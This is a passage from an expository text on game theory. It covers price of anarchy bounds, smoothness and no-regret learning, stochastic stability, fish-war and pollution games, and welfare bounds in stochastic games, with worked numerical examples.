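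The prisoner's dilemma with 1 added to every payoff reproduces the figures in their example. Mutual cooperation now pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 2 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 1. The usual price of anarchy is 4/6, or 0.67. Tripling Row's payoffs raises the total for mutual defection to 8 and makes Row's lone defection the social optimum, with 12 + 1 = 13, so the ratio moves to 8/13, or 0.62. The products are 4 for mutual defection and 9 for mutual cooperation before the change, and 12 and 27 after it. The ratio is 4/9 both times. (Their general definition takes a weighted geometric mean instead of the plain product. With equal weights that turns 4/9 into its square root, 2/3.)

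The ratio is now invariant, but it depends on the baseline. The surpluses of 3 and 2 assume a baseline worth 1 point less to each agent than being the lone cooperator. If the baseline were 10 points lower, the surpluses would be 13 and 12 and the ratio would be 144/169, or about 0.85. Unless the situation itself fixes the baseline, choosing one is as arbitrary as choosing a zero point. In the allocation problems that Shilov and colleagues have in mind, the situation often does fix it, because getting no share of a resource is a natural baseline, but the prisoner's dilemma has no such outcome.

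A product also ranks outcomes differently from a sum. In the same game, a lone defection and mutual defection both have a product of 4 (4 × 1 and 2 × 2), although their sums are 5 and 4. Multiplication penalises inequality, which some readers will welcome, but adopting it changes what counts as a good outcome as well as how to measure the distance from it. Shilov and colleagues themselves maintain that nobody can fully understand the cost of decentralisation without knowing whether agents' payoffs are comparable. For minutes on the road or money spent on a shared facility, the common unit and the zero point are usually clear enough to make a ratio of sums informative.

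## Smooth games: welfare guarantees for agents that are still learning

A bound on the worst equilibrium is useful only if agents reach an equilibrium, and they may not. Some games have several equilibria, and agents have no way to tell which one to aim for. Even with two players, no known method finds an equilibrium quickly in every game. And where an equilibrium requires randomising, an agent has no reason to stick to the exact probabilities, because every action it mixes gives it the same expected payoff. Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008) raised these objections in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy* and made a weaker assumption, that agents play the same game repeatedly and learn well enough to have little regret. In many games, the welfare bounds for Nash equilibria hold unchanged for these agents.

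### Regret and coarse correlated equilibrium

An agent's regret is the average payoff it would have earned by playing its best single action in every round, with the other agents' actions unchanged, minus the average payoff it actually earned. If a commuter who tries various routes averages 40 minutes a day, and the best single route, the back road, would have averaged 35 over the same days, the commuter's regret is 5 minutes a day.

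No-regret learning brings this figure to zero or below as the number of rounds grows, whatever the other agents do. James Hannan found the first such method in the 1950s. A common type gives every action a weight, raises the weights of actions that do well, and picks actions at random in proportion to their weights. With typical methods, regret shrinks like 1/√T over T rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. Some versions use only the payoff of the action taken, and none requires information about what the other agents want.

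The actions of no-regret agents may never converge, but the overall frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions in which no agent gains by switching to a fixed action before the joint action is drawn. A correlated equilibrium is stricter: a mediator draws a joint action and privately tells each agent its own part, and no agent gains by disobeying even after hearing it. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the agents' draws are independent.

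*Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) gives an example in which these concepts differ. Four agents each choose one of six servers, numbered 0 to 5, and the delay on a server equals the number of agents using it.

| How the agents choose | Expected delay for each | Type of equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Each uses a different server | 1 | Pure Nash |
| Each picks a server at random | 1.5 | Mixed Nash |
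| A mediator puts two agents together and two alone, on three random servers | 1.5 | Correlated |
| The same, but the three servers are always 0, 2, 4 or 1, 3, 5 | 1.5 | Coarse correlated |

In the last row, an agent that commits in advance to server 3 will find an average of 0.5 other agents there, so its expected delay is still 1.5. But an agent that the mediator sends to server 2 can infer that everyone is on an even-numbered server, so it could switch to server 3 and have it to itself. If the four agents cycled through all these arrangements for years, each could do better by reacting to the pattern, but none would have any regret, because regret compares an agent's record only with fixed actions.

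### The smoothness inequality

Let s be any joint action, s* the social optimum and W the social welfare. Starting from s, let one agent switch to its part of the optimum while all the others stay where they are, and write down that agent's payoff. Do this for each agent in turn, always starting from s, and add up the payoffs. Roughgarden calls a game (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every s,

Σ uᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λW(s*) − μW(s).

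Here s₋ᵢ is what everyone except agent i does in s, λ is a positive constant, and μ is a constant greater than −1. The inequality limits how much agents can damage one another's prospects. Each agent would get some payoff by switching to its part of the optimum while the others stick to s. However badly the others behave, these payoffs must add up to at least a fixed share of the optimal welfare, minus a fixed multiple of the welfare that s already provides.

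If s is a Nash equilibrium, then

W(s) = Σ uᵢ(s) ≥ Σ uᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λW(s*) − μW(s).

The first inequality holds because no agent gains by switching, and the second follows from smoothness. Moving μW(s) to the left-hand side and dividing by 1 + μ gives W(s) ≥ λ/(1 + μ) × W(s*), so welfare at every equilibrium is at least λ/(1 + μ) of the social optimum.

This proof uses the equilibrium condition only to rule out a switch to s*ᵢ, which is a fixed action. A coarse correlated equilibrium rules out the same switch. The smoothness inequality itself holds for every s, whether or not s is stable, so it also holds on average over any distribution. Every coarse correlated equilibrium therefore keeps the same fraction of the optimum. For agents that are still learning, let R be the sum of their regrets after T rounds. The same lines then give

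average welfare ≥ (λW(s*) − R)/(1 + μ),

and the guarantee approaches the old one as R goes to zero. It doesn't matter which algorithms the agents use, or whether they use any, as long as their regret is low.

Blum and colleagues named the worst ratio for such agents the "price of total anarchy" and calculated it separately for several classes of games. Roughgarden's theorem covers all games with known constants.

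### Where the constants come from

Adrian Vetta's valid utility games model agents that choose sites, such as places to open a clinic. Welfare depends on which sites are in use. An extra site never lowers welfare, and it adds less when more of the others are already in use. Each agent's payoff is at least what its presence adds to welfare, and the payoffs sum to at most W. (The remainder may go to other people whose welfare counts, such as patients. The proof still works, with W(s) ≥ Σ uᵢ(s) as its first step.)

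These games are (1, 1)-smooth. Adding the optimal sites to those in use in s, one agent's at a time, raises welfare by at least W(s*) − W(s), because all the optimal sites are in use by the end. If an agent switches to its optimal sites alone, it adds at least as much welfare as those sites add in this sequence, because fewer other sites are in use. Its payoff is at least what it adds, so the payoffs from switching alone sum to at least W(s*) − W(s). This is the smoothness inequality with both constants equal to 1, so every equilibrium has at least half the optimal welfare.

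Two agents are enough for an equilibrium to have only half the optimal welfare. In one example, sites A and B are each worth 1 if anyone covers them, and each agent's payoff is the welfare it adds. The first agent can cover either site, and the second can cover only A. If the first covers A, the second can add nothing. The first gets 1 at A and would also get 1 at B, so it has no reason to move. Welfare is then 1, when it could be 2. The equilibrium depends on this tie, because the first agent would move to B if B were worth slightly more.

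Blum and colleagues found that the guarantee of one half also holds when any number of additional agents behave erratically or maliciously. The proof above suggests that this is because extra sites can't lower welfare, so the learning agents still secure half of what they could have achieved by themselves. Other games lack this protection, and in some of them a few erratic agents can leave everyone far worse off.

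The weaker assumption still restricts how agents can behave. Goemans and colleagues had earlier studied valid utility games in which agents take turns, each switching to its best reply to the others' current actions. Such play can cycle, and with n agents, welfare can fall short of the optimum by a factor of n instead of 2. Blum and colleagues point out that in the example behind this result, each agent's average payoff tends to zero as n grows, although each could guarantee itself 1 in every round. A no-regret learner would find the action that guarantees this payoff.

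For costs, smoothness requires Σ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s), with μ below 1. The cost of an equilibrium is then at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum. In congestion games with linear delays, λ is 5/3 and μ is 1/3. Take a server whose delay equals its number of users, with z users in s and y users in the optimum. Each of those y agents, switching alone, would find at most z + 1 users there, so their total delay would be at most y(z + 1). For whole numbers, y(z + 1) is at most (5/3)y² + (1/3)z², where y² and z² are the server's shares of the total delay in the optimum and in s. Summing over the servers gives the smoothness inequality, so the bound is (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2, as in the previous section. The three firms with main and backup servers reach this bound because each of their servers has y = 1 and z = 1 or 2, which makes y(z + 1) equal to (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

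The bound weakens gradually if agents are only close to equilibrium. When no agent's delay is more than 10% above what it could get by switching, the ratio in these games is at most 2.89.

Roughgarden also proved that smoothness gives the best possible worst-case bound for congestion games with any given family of delay functions. In the worst case over the whole family, learners therefore do no worse than agents at a pure Nash equilibrium. For auctions, *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) lists a welfare guarantee of 1 − 1/e, or 63%, when items are sold in simultaneous first-price auctions and extra items are worth less to bidders who already have some. Welfare there includes the seller's revenue.

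### Games where smoothness says little

In the stag hunt, the best constants are λ = 1 and μ = 4/3, which guarantee only 3/7 of the optimal welfare, while the worst equilibrium achieves 3/4. The inequality covers only switches to the optimum, which here means hunting stag, so it doesn't account for the payoff of 3 that each hunter can secure by hunting hare.

A game that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964 is worse still. It amounts to rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they tie. Against any opponent, the three actions have payoffs that sum to 1 in each round, so the best fixed action averages at least 1/3. Two agents without regret therefore get at least 2/3 between them, out of a possible 1. In one optimum, Row plays rock and Column plays scissors. If both are currently playing rock, Row's part of that optimum ties and Column's loses. The left-hand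 side of the inequality is then 0 and so is W(s), so λ can't be positive and smoothness guarantees nothing. If Column's part of the optimum is instead an even mix of scissors and paper, λ and μ are both 1/2, but the guarantee is only 1/3.

In *The Limits of Smoothness*, Nadav and Roughgarden identified another reason the bounds can be loose. Because the smoothness inequality sums over agents, it must also cover outcomes in which one agent has large regret, provided another would have lost at least as much by switching. The first agent would not keep playing the same way for long. They showed that the resulting gap between the smoothness bound and the actual price of anarchy for coarse correlated equilibria can be arbitrarily large.

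The results so far also depend on measuring welfare by a sum. According to *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019), smoothness does not apply if the agents' costs ever sum to less than the social cost, and its bound is not tight if they always sum to more. The load on the busiest link, which Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou used as the social cost, is an example of the second case. With this social cost, learning agents can do worse than agents in equilibrium. Blum and colleagues proved that with n links, the ratio for no-regret agents can grow on the order of √n, much faster than the logarithmic growth for Nash equilibria.

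A simple example has 100 agents and 100 links. In each round, ten randomly chosen agents share one random link and the other 90 each have a link to themselves. An agent's expected delay is (10 × 10 + 90 × 1)/100, or 1.9. Always using the same link would give it 1.99, so no agent has any regret. The average delay looks fine, but the busiest link carries 10 agents in every round, compared with about 4 when everyone picks at random and 1 at the optimum.

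### When the game drifts

An agent can have no regret and still be slow to adapt when conditions change. *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (Crippa, Gur and Light, 2025) gives an example with two sellers who can each charge 1 or 2 over a season. In the first half, customers care little about price, and each seller does better by charging 2 whatever the other does. In the second half, customers care more about price, and charging 1 is better. In 750 simulations of the season with a standard no-regret algorithm, the sellers converged on the high price in the first half but failed to converge on the low price in the second.

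The demand formula in the example shows how this is compatible with having no regret. If both sellers charge 2 all season, each earns about 0.96 per potential customer in the first half and 0.77 in the second. A seller that charged 1 throughout would have earned 0.66 and then 0.78, which is less overall. (The sellers as a pair are better off for missing the new equilibrium, where they would earn only 0.47 each. Their customers pay for it.)

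The welfare guarantee weakens when the game changes over time, because the proof compares each agent's play with its part of the optimum, which changes too. Low regret against every fixed action then no longer ensures low regret against the action that was optimal at the time. Crippa and colleagues show that the guarantee is better if agents have low regret against sequences of actions that switch as often as the game changes, provided changes are rare compared with the number of rounds. Agents can achieve this by restarting an ordinary no-regret algorithm at suitable intervals. In a game that never changes, the stricter standard doesn't improve the worst case.

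Random variation around a stable pattern does much less harm than drift. Hartline and colleagues proved that the smoothness guarantee still holds on average over time in auctions where bidders are drawn at random each time from fixed populations. Drift and random variation both come from outside the game, but in stochastic games the agents' own actions change the state, so smoothness needs a different treatment.

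### How often the worst case turns up

Typical welfare can be higher than the guaranteed half of the optimum. In *Toward Understanding the Value of Anarchy*, Wesley and Brown (2026) generated 18,000 random problems with 2 to 6 agents and 2 to 9 resources. Each resource had a random value between 0 and 1, each agent could cover one resource from its own random list, and welfare was the total value of the covered resources. An agent's payoff was what it added to that total, so these are valid utility games with a guarantee of one half. Agents took turns switching to their best reply until none could gain by switching, and the simulation tried every possible order of turns.

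| Average share of the optimum | All 18,000 problems | The 9,647 problems whose equilibria differ in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Best replies, average over orders | 0.985 | 0.972 |
| All equilibria, average | 0.981 | 0.965 |
| Best replies, worst order | 0.961 | 0.926 |
| Worst equilibrium | 0.952 | 0.911 |

The worst equilibrium across all the problems achieved 51.5% of the optimum. Having agents take turns also led to better equilibria than picking an agent at random, but by less than one percentage point. The difference is statistically significant, which is unsurprising with thousands of paired comparisons.

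Wesley and Brown then hid some agents' actions from others, one link at a time, and had agents assume that anyone they couldn't see was doing nothing. This produced about 270,000 problems, including the originals. In just under 4% of them, the worst result was half the optimum or less. Some had no equilibrium.

These numbers support the suspicion that the worst case in this class depends on coincidences such as the tie between sites A and B. They provide little evidence about games with real conflict, because here every agent's payoff is its contribution to the group, so each switch that helps the agent also helps the group when everyone can see everyone else. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same turn-taking procedure always reaches the worst outcome.

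### The price of stochastic anarchy

Some bad equilibria do not survive occasional mistakes by the agents. *The Price of Stochastic Anarchy*, by Chung, Ligett and colleagues, measures welfare after removing such equilibria. "Stochastic" here refers to noise in how agents learn. The game itself is not a stochastic game, because it has no changing state.

Their agents remember a fixed number of recent rounds. In each round, an agent samples some of these remembered rounds and repeats the action with the best payoff in the sample. With a small probability, it instead picks an action at random. As this probability approaches zero, the game is almost always in one of a few "stochastically stable" states. The price of stochastic anarchy compares the worst of these states with the optimum.

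Suppose two agents each have a job to run on one of two machines. Each job takes 1 minute on its own machine and 100 on the other, and jobs that share a machine both finish when the total work is done. If each job is on the wrong machine, both take 100 minutes, but an agent that switched alone would wait 101, so this is an equilibrium. Its price of anarchy is 100, and replacing 100 with a larger number makes the price of anarchy arbitrarily high. If both agents pick the right machine by mistake in the same round, each finishes in 1 minute, the best result it can remember, and both may keep repeating that choice. Two mistakes are therefore enough to leave the bad equilibrium, while leaving the good one takes enough mistakes to fill an agent's entire sample. With a reasonably large sample, only the good equilibrium is stochastically stable.

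Chung and colleagues proved that the price of stochastic anarchy, measured by the load on the busiest machine, is 2 across all games with two jobs and two machines. For m machines it is at least m and always finite, whereas the ordinary price of anarchy can be arbitrarily large. Their upper bound grows exponentially, but they conjecture that the true value is roughly proportional to m.

Noise does not always favour the better equilibrium. In the models Skyrms studied, it eventually pushed stag hunters towards hare, but under the imitation rule of Chung and colleagues it would push them towards stag, because two hunters who once caught a stag by accident would remember that as their best result. The outcome depends on how the agents learn, and reaching it can take a long time. If each of the two agents with jobs picks at random 1% of the time, both pick the right machine by mistake about once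 in 40,000 rounds.

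## Shared resources that shrink: the fishery game

In most of the games so far, a bad choice harms the group in the round when agents make it. Overfishing also harms the group later, because a fish caught today leaves no offspring. The loss in the fishery game exists because the stock carries over from one season to the next. If somebody restocked the sea each spring, however many fish the boats had left, leaving fish behind would be pointless. Countries that caught everything and shared it equally would be at the social optimum, and they could only disagree about the shares.

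### The fish war

*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models two countries that fish the same waters. The derivation here allows any number of countries, n.

Each season starts with a stock x of fish. Country i catches cᵢ and gets a payoff of log cᵢ, so a 10% larger catch is worth the same to a country whether it catches a lot or a little. The fish left over, y, grow to yᵅ by the next season, where α is between 0 and 1. Without fishing, the stock would settle at 1. The discount factor is β. Fishing costs nothing, and the game is a stochastic game in which every transition is certain.

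Start with a single owner of the whole stock, and guess that a stock x is worth V(x) = K + B log x, where K and B are constants. The owner chooses y to maximise

log(x − y) + β(K + αB log y).

At the maximum, 1/(x − y) = αβB/y, so one more fish is worth as much caught as left in the sea. The owner therefore leaves a fraction αβB/(1 + αβB) of the stock. The catch and the remainder are both proportional to x, so the coefficient of log x in the maximised total is 1 + αβB. The guess is right if B = 1 + αβB, or B = 1/(1 − αβ). Substituting this value of B gives y = αβx. A planner who maximises the total payoff of n countries splits the catch equally, which changes only the constant K, so joint planning also leaves a fraction αβ of the stock.

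Now let the countries decide separately, using Markov strategies, and suppose that each of the others catches a fraction w of the stock. The remaining country can divide only m = (1 − (n − 1)w)x between its catch and the sea. Its problem is the owner's problem with m in place of x, so it leaves αβm. In a symmetric equilibrium it also ends up catching a fraction w, so the share left, 1 − nw, has to equal αβ(1 − (n − 1)w). Solving for w gives

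w = (1 − αβ)/(n − (n − 1)αβ)
share left = αβ/(n − (n − 1)αβ).

*Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018) reaches the same formula for w by a different route.

If the countries always leave a share s, the stock settles where x = (sx)ᵅ, which is at s raised to the power α/(1 − α). For α = 0.5 that power is 1, so the long-run stock equals the share left. With β = 0.9, the results are:

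| | Share left, and long-run stock | Total catch per season in the long run | Change in catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint planning | 0.450 | 0.248 | |
| 2 selfish countries | 0.290 | 0.206 | −17% |
| 5 selfish countries | 0.141 | 0.121 | −51% |
| 10 selfish countries | 0.076 | 0.070 | −72% |

Under these strategies, a very small stock grows by more than the countries take, so the stock settles at a positive level for any fixed number of countries. That level falls towards zero as the number of countries grows. The 2018 paper mistakenly says that the stock itself tends to zero.

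The long-run catch slightly overstates the loss, because overfishing raises catches at first. If two countries start from the planned stock of 0.45 and fish selfishly, they catch 0.319 in the first season and 0.257 in the second, compared with 0.248 per season under the plan. From the third season on, they always catch less than they would under the plan. A ratio of payoffs would be meaningless because payoffs here are logarithms, whose zero point depends on the unit of weight. The loss can instead be measured as the permanent cut in planned catches that would hurt each country as much as selfish fishing does, with future seasons discounted. This cut is about 10% for two countries, 40% for five and 61% for ten, whatever the initial stock.

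### Who benefits from a fish left in the sea

A country that leaves an extra fish gives up some catch now for a larger stock next season, but the other countries will take part of the increase. The other country takes 35% of any addition to the stock when there are two countries, and the other nine take 83% when there are ten. The country that held back benefits only from the rest, so it leaves 65% of what the planner would leave when there are two countries (0.65 × 0.45 = 0.29) and 17% when there are ten. Each country's catch today reduces what the others can take later, which is an externality that works through the state.

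Countries overfish in Levhari and Mirman's model only because each expects the others to catch more whenever there are more fish. If each country committed in advance to a fixed catch for every season, only that country would benefit from an extra fish it left. The equations in the 2018 paper would then give the planner's share αβ, so selfish countries would fish at the optimum. Such commitments are hard to believe, because a country that found more fish than expected would want to catch more.

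The assumed number of users also matters. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968) that herdsmen who share a pasture will keep adding animals until they ruin it. Akao and Sorger (2012) point out in *On the sustainability of a common property resource* that his argument describes open access, where newcomers arrive as long as there is any profit to be made. A resource with a fixed set of users is a different case. The fish war shows both, since the stock stays positive for any given number of users n and tends to zero only as n grows without limit. For a related model, *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* gives an exact condition for an equilibrium in which everyone harvests as hard as they can, and a large enough number of players meets it.

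The other assumption is that fishing is free. *Harvesting the Commons* (Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger, 2018) includes harvesting costs and finds that when the population is small relative to those costs, people who share an unmanaged resource harvest it at the collectively optimal rate. Each user's own costs then lead them to stop before the damage to others becomes significant.

### Too many fish

The equilibrium of the fish war is one of several equilibria in Markov strategies (Markov equilibria), and its derivation does not show that it is the worst or the best of them. *The Tragedy of the Commons?* (Dutta and Sundaram, 1993) characterised all the Markov equilibria of games of this type, including some in which the countries catch too little, so the stock stays above its optimal level.

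A small lake shows how this can happen. Two countries fish it, each can land up to 4 tonnes a season, and payoffs are simply tonnes caught, with a discount factor of 0.9. The stock recovers in steps:

| Tonnes left after fishing | Tonnes at the start of next season |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 12 |
| At least 4 but less than 10 | 8 |
| Less than 4 | 0 |

A lake with 12 tonnes of fish can support a catch of 2 tonnes a season forever, and a lake with 8 tonnes can support 4. Starting from 12, the best plan is to take 8 tonnes in the first season and 4 each season after that, which is worth 8 + 0.9 × 40 = 44, or 22 for each country.

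Suppose each country takes 1 tonne when the lake holds 12 and as much as it can when the lake holds 8. At 8 tonnes, a country that expects the other to take 4 can do no better than take the remaining 4. Holding back would preserve the lake for one more season, but 4 tonnes next season are worth only 3.6 now. A lake with 8 tonnes is therefore worth 4 to each country. At 12 tonnes, a country that keeps taking 1 tonne gets a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If it takes more, it gets at most 4 now and 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 later, for a total of 7.6. Both countries therefore stay at 1 tonne. They keep the lake fuller than they should because each rightly expects the other to take as much as it can once the stock drops to 8. As a result, each gets 10 when it could have had 22.

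These are Markov strategies, but the catch jumps when the stock crosses a threshold, whereas catches in the fish war vary smoothly with the stock. Jaakkola and Wagener (2026), in *Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games*, explain that Dutta and Sundaram relied on a similar trigger, and that such a threat is credible only if no country can undo the damage by itself. Otherwise a country could overfish, hold back until the stock recovered, and escape the consequences. In Dutta and Sundaram's example, discrete seasons prevent this because no country can restore the stock alone after even a small excess catch. The lake also meets the condition, because a full stock never returns once it is gone.

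The lake also has an equilibrium that reaches the optimum, in which each country takes 4 tonnes at a stock of 12 and 2 tonnes at a stock of 8. This is possible because growth comes in steps, so one tonne too many at the lower stock would empty the lake. By contrast, Dutta and Sundaram proved that in games like the fish war, every Markov equilibrium gives the countries less than they could have had, even when it protects the fish, so the size of the stock is a poor guide to welfare.

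The range of possible outcomes is very wide. *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* shows that its games have infinitely many Markov equilibria if the resource is productive enough. All of them eventually lead to overuse, but some keep the stock arbitrarily close to the efficient level for arbitrarily long. Akao and Sorger proved a broader result about rules that determine next season's stock from this season's. Suppose that under such a rule, a change in this season's stock never changes next season's by more than L times as much. Then for any number of players from two upwards and any discount factor up to 1/L², some game with ordinary-looking assumptions has a Markov equilibrium that follows the rule.

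That theorem has limited implications for any particular fishery, because Akao and Sorger first pick the path and then build payoffs to fit it. Those payoffs may depend on the stock as well as the catch, and the players may have to be very impatient. In one example, where the stock follows the logistic map (a textbook source of chaotic behaviour), the discount factor is about 0.011, so players value a payoff next season at about 1% of the same payoff this season. The theorem does show that sharing alone doesn't determine whether a resource collapses. The outcome also depends on the resource's growth, the users' payoffs and patience, and which equilibrium they are in.

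### Pollution and strategies that bend

Unlike a fishery's stock, a pollution stock does harm, and it grows when countries act selfishly. Dockner and Long (1993), in *International Pollution Control*, modelled two countries in continuous time. Country i emits Eᵢ and gets a benefit of AEᵢ − Eᵢ²/2 from the production that causes the emissions. Each country suffers damage of sP²/2 from the pollution stock P. The stock grows by E₁ + E₂ and shrinks by kP through natural decay, and both countries discount the future at a rate r.

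If the two countries plan jointly, the stock settles at

P = 2A(k + r)/(k(k + r) + 4s).

Without an agreement, in one equilibrium each country's emissions fall linearly as the pollution stock rises. This weakens the incentive to cut emissions, because each country expects the other to offset part of any extra pollution by cutting back, and to respond to any cleanup by emitting more. The fish war has the same problem, since other countries catch part of whatever one country leaves.

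Dockner and Long then allowed emissions to depend on the stock in a curved way, and found many more equilibria, each leading to its own long-run level of pollution. Their formula for the lower limit of these levels simplifies neatly. It is the formula for joint planning with 2r in place of r. The less the countries discount the future, the closer they can get to the efficient level without any agreement. With A, k and s all equal to 1, the long-run stocks are:

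| Discount rate r | Joint planning | Lower limit, curved strategies | Straight-line strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.403 | 0.406 | 0.803 |
| 0.1 | 0.431 | 0.462 | 0.832 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.857 | 1.062 |

Two countries that ignored the damage altogether would end up with a pollution stock of 2. At low discount rates, the straight-line equilibrium leaves about twice as much pollution as joint planning. The best curved strategies remove almost all of this excess, but only when discount rates are low. The table compares only the stocks, while welfare also depends on the payoffs the countries receive before reaching them.

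Dockner and Long warned against concluding that governments should leave pollution alone. Their model has no uncertainty, and the two countries are identical. The countries also have to pick matching strategies from an infinite set, and nothing in the model determines which ones. If they discount the future heavily, they still do better with an agreement.

The curved strategies also have a technical gap that later critics took seriously. Each strategy specifies emissions only for a certain range of pollution levels. If a country pushed pollution outside that range, the strategies would not determine what happened next, so nobody could calculate whether the country would benefit. It is therefore unclear whether these strategies are equilibria.

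Jaakkola and Wagener repaired this by letting emissions jump at certain stocks, as the catch does in the lake. They then described all the symmetric Markov equilibria with any finite number of jumps, in a climate model of the same form as Dockner and Long's. The straight-line equilibrium, the focus of most earlier research, is the worst of the large class in which a tiny change in the stock never makes a country's prospects drop suddenly. Every other equilibrium in that class is at least as good for all countries from every starting point.

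Jaakkola and Wagener roughly quantify the difference using five identical "major powers" and a discount rate of 1.5% a year. The straight-line equilibrium achieves a little more than half of the gain that full cooperation would bring over ignoring the damage. The best equilibrium for a given initial stock achieves between 80% and 100% of that gain. They call the calibration stylised, so these figures illustrate that the choice of equilibrium can matter a great deal, but they are not estimates for actual climate policy.

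In the best equilibrium from an initial stock of 500 billion tonnes of carbon, the countries emit freely for 13 years, until the stock reaches 610 billion. Each then immediately cuts its emissions to 0.12 billion tonnes a year, compared with about 2 billion if it ignored the damage. They keep to this because if any country emitted more, all would let their emissions rise and the stock would drift much higher (to 3,700 billion tonnes in a similar equilibrium that Jaakkola and Wagener plot). The incentives are better than under the straight-line strategies because an extra tonne makes the other countries emit more instead of less. The efficient long-run stock in the calibration is 1,000 billion tonnes, so the countries emit too fast at first and then cut back too early, which is the kind of underuse that Dutta and Sundaram described.

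Other equilibria are worse than the straight-line one if the stock is already high. When all the other countries emit heavily, one country may be unable to stop the stock from rising even by emitting nothing, so it has no reason to hold back. Every country then emits heavily.

Jaakkola and Wagener conclude that climate negotiations may be more useful for choosing a good equilibrium than for dividing the small gains available in a bad one. Much of what looks like conflict would then be miscoordination, as in the stag hunt. Their caveats weaken this conclusion somewhat. The model leaves out the cost of cutting emissions overnight, and they expect but have not proved that the equilibria survive small random disturbances. More seriously, the threat that sustains the good equilibrium would hurt every country if carried out. After an excess, all of them would prefer to renegotiate, and countries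 that expect this have less to fear from causing the excess. The same problem arises when countries punish overuse according to who was responsible. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) examines which threats of that kind would survive renegotiation in the fish war.

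## Price of anarchy bounds for stochastic games

Finding how much welfare is lost at equilibrium in the fishery and pollution games required solving them in full. In one-shot games, smoothness bounds this loss without a full solution, and many stochastic games consist of stages for which such bounds already exist. If equilibrium play loses at most half of the welfare in any stage, one might hope that the same holds for the whole game.

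When agents' actions don't affect the next state, for instance because only the weather changes the state, agents with Markov strategies play a separate one-shot game at each stage. A price of anarchy bound that holds at every stage then also holds for total welfare. When actions affect later stages, total welfare can fall below the level the bound guarantees.

### Two harmless stages

A small example comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics*. Two agents each choose A or B once and live with the choice for two stages. An agent that chooses A is at location X in both stages, and an agent that chooses B is at Y. Payoffs depend only on the two locations, and both agents get the same payoff:

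| Choices | First stage | Second stage | Total for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| One chooses A, the other B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both choose B | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Played alone, the first stage has a price of anarchy of 1/2. In its worst equilibrium, each agent goes to X or Y with equal probability and expects 1 point instead of the optimal 2. The second stage has a price of anarchy of 1, because each agent gets one point more at Y wherever the other agent goes. Both agents therefore go to Y, which is optimal.

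In the game as a whole, if Column chooses A with probability p, Row expects 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from A and p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p from B. These are equal at p = 3/4. When both agents choose A with this probability, neither can gain by changing, and each expects 1.75, although both could have had 4. The price of anarchy is 7/16, or about 0.44, which is lower than in either stage.

That mixture is not an equilibrium of either stage. An agent facing it would earn one point more from X than from Y in the first stage and one point less in the second. These differences cancel, so the agents keep to the mixture, and the second stage yields 0.5 instead of 2. A stage's price of anarchy covers only the equilibria of that stage, and agents in an equilibrium of the whole game need not play one of these in each stage.

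The drop from 1/2 to 7/16 is small, but other payoffs make it much larger:

| Choices | First stage | Second stage | Total for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| One chooses A, the other B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Both choose B | 0 | 100 | 100 |

In the first stage X is always better, and in the second Y is always better. Each stage alone has one equilibrium, which is also its optimum, so both stages have a price of anarchy of 1. But in the whole game, it is an equilibrium for both agents to choose A, because an agent that switched alone would get 3 instead of 4. This equilibrium achieves 4% of the optimal welfare, and replacing 100 with a larger number would make that share arbitrarily small.

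### Agents whose states move separately

In some stochastic games, smoothness extends from the stages to the whole game even though the price of anarchy does not. Zhang and colleagues prove this for games in which each agent has its own state, such as a robot's position on a map. An agent's next state depends only on its own current state and action, but its payoff may depend on every agent's state and action. Each agent sees only its own state and bases its action on that alone.

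Let z be the states and actions of all agents at some stage, z* any other combination, and v the welfare at that stage. The game is smooth if, at every stage and for every z and z*,

Σ [rᵢ(z) − rᵢ(z*ᵢ, z₋ᵢ)] ≤ (1 + μ)v(z) − λv(z*).

When the payoffs add up to v, this inequality is a rearrangement of the one for one-shot games, but it also allows payoffs that add up to more or less than v. Checking it requires only the payoffs at each stage, not the long-run value of play. The theorem is that if the inequality holds, every Nash equilibrium of the whole game achieves at least λ/(1 + μ) of the optimal welfare.

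The proof uses two complete histories of play, drawn independently, one from the equilibrium and the other from the optimal joint plan. It then forms a third history by combining agent i's states and actions from the optimal history with the other agents' states and actions from the equilibrium history. This combined history has the same probability distribution as play in which agent i switches to its part of the optimal plan while the others keep their equilibrium strategies.

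This step needs independence. Agent i's switch doesn't move the other agents to different states, and they can't react to it, because they see only their own states. The same pair of histories therefore serves for every agent's switch. Applying the smoothness inequality at each stage, adding up the stages and averaging over all pairs of histories gives

0 ≤ Σ [Jᵢ(equilibrium) − Jᵢ(agent i switches)] ≤ (1 + μ)W(equilibrium) − λW(optimum),

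where Jᵢ is agent i's total payoff and W is total welfare. Rearranging gives the bound, as in one-shot games. If the agents are only near an equilibrium, and the gains they could still make by switching add up to ε, the guaranteed welfare falls by ε/(1 + μ).

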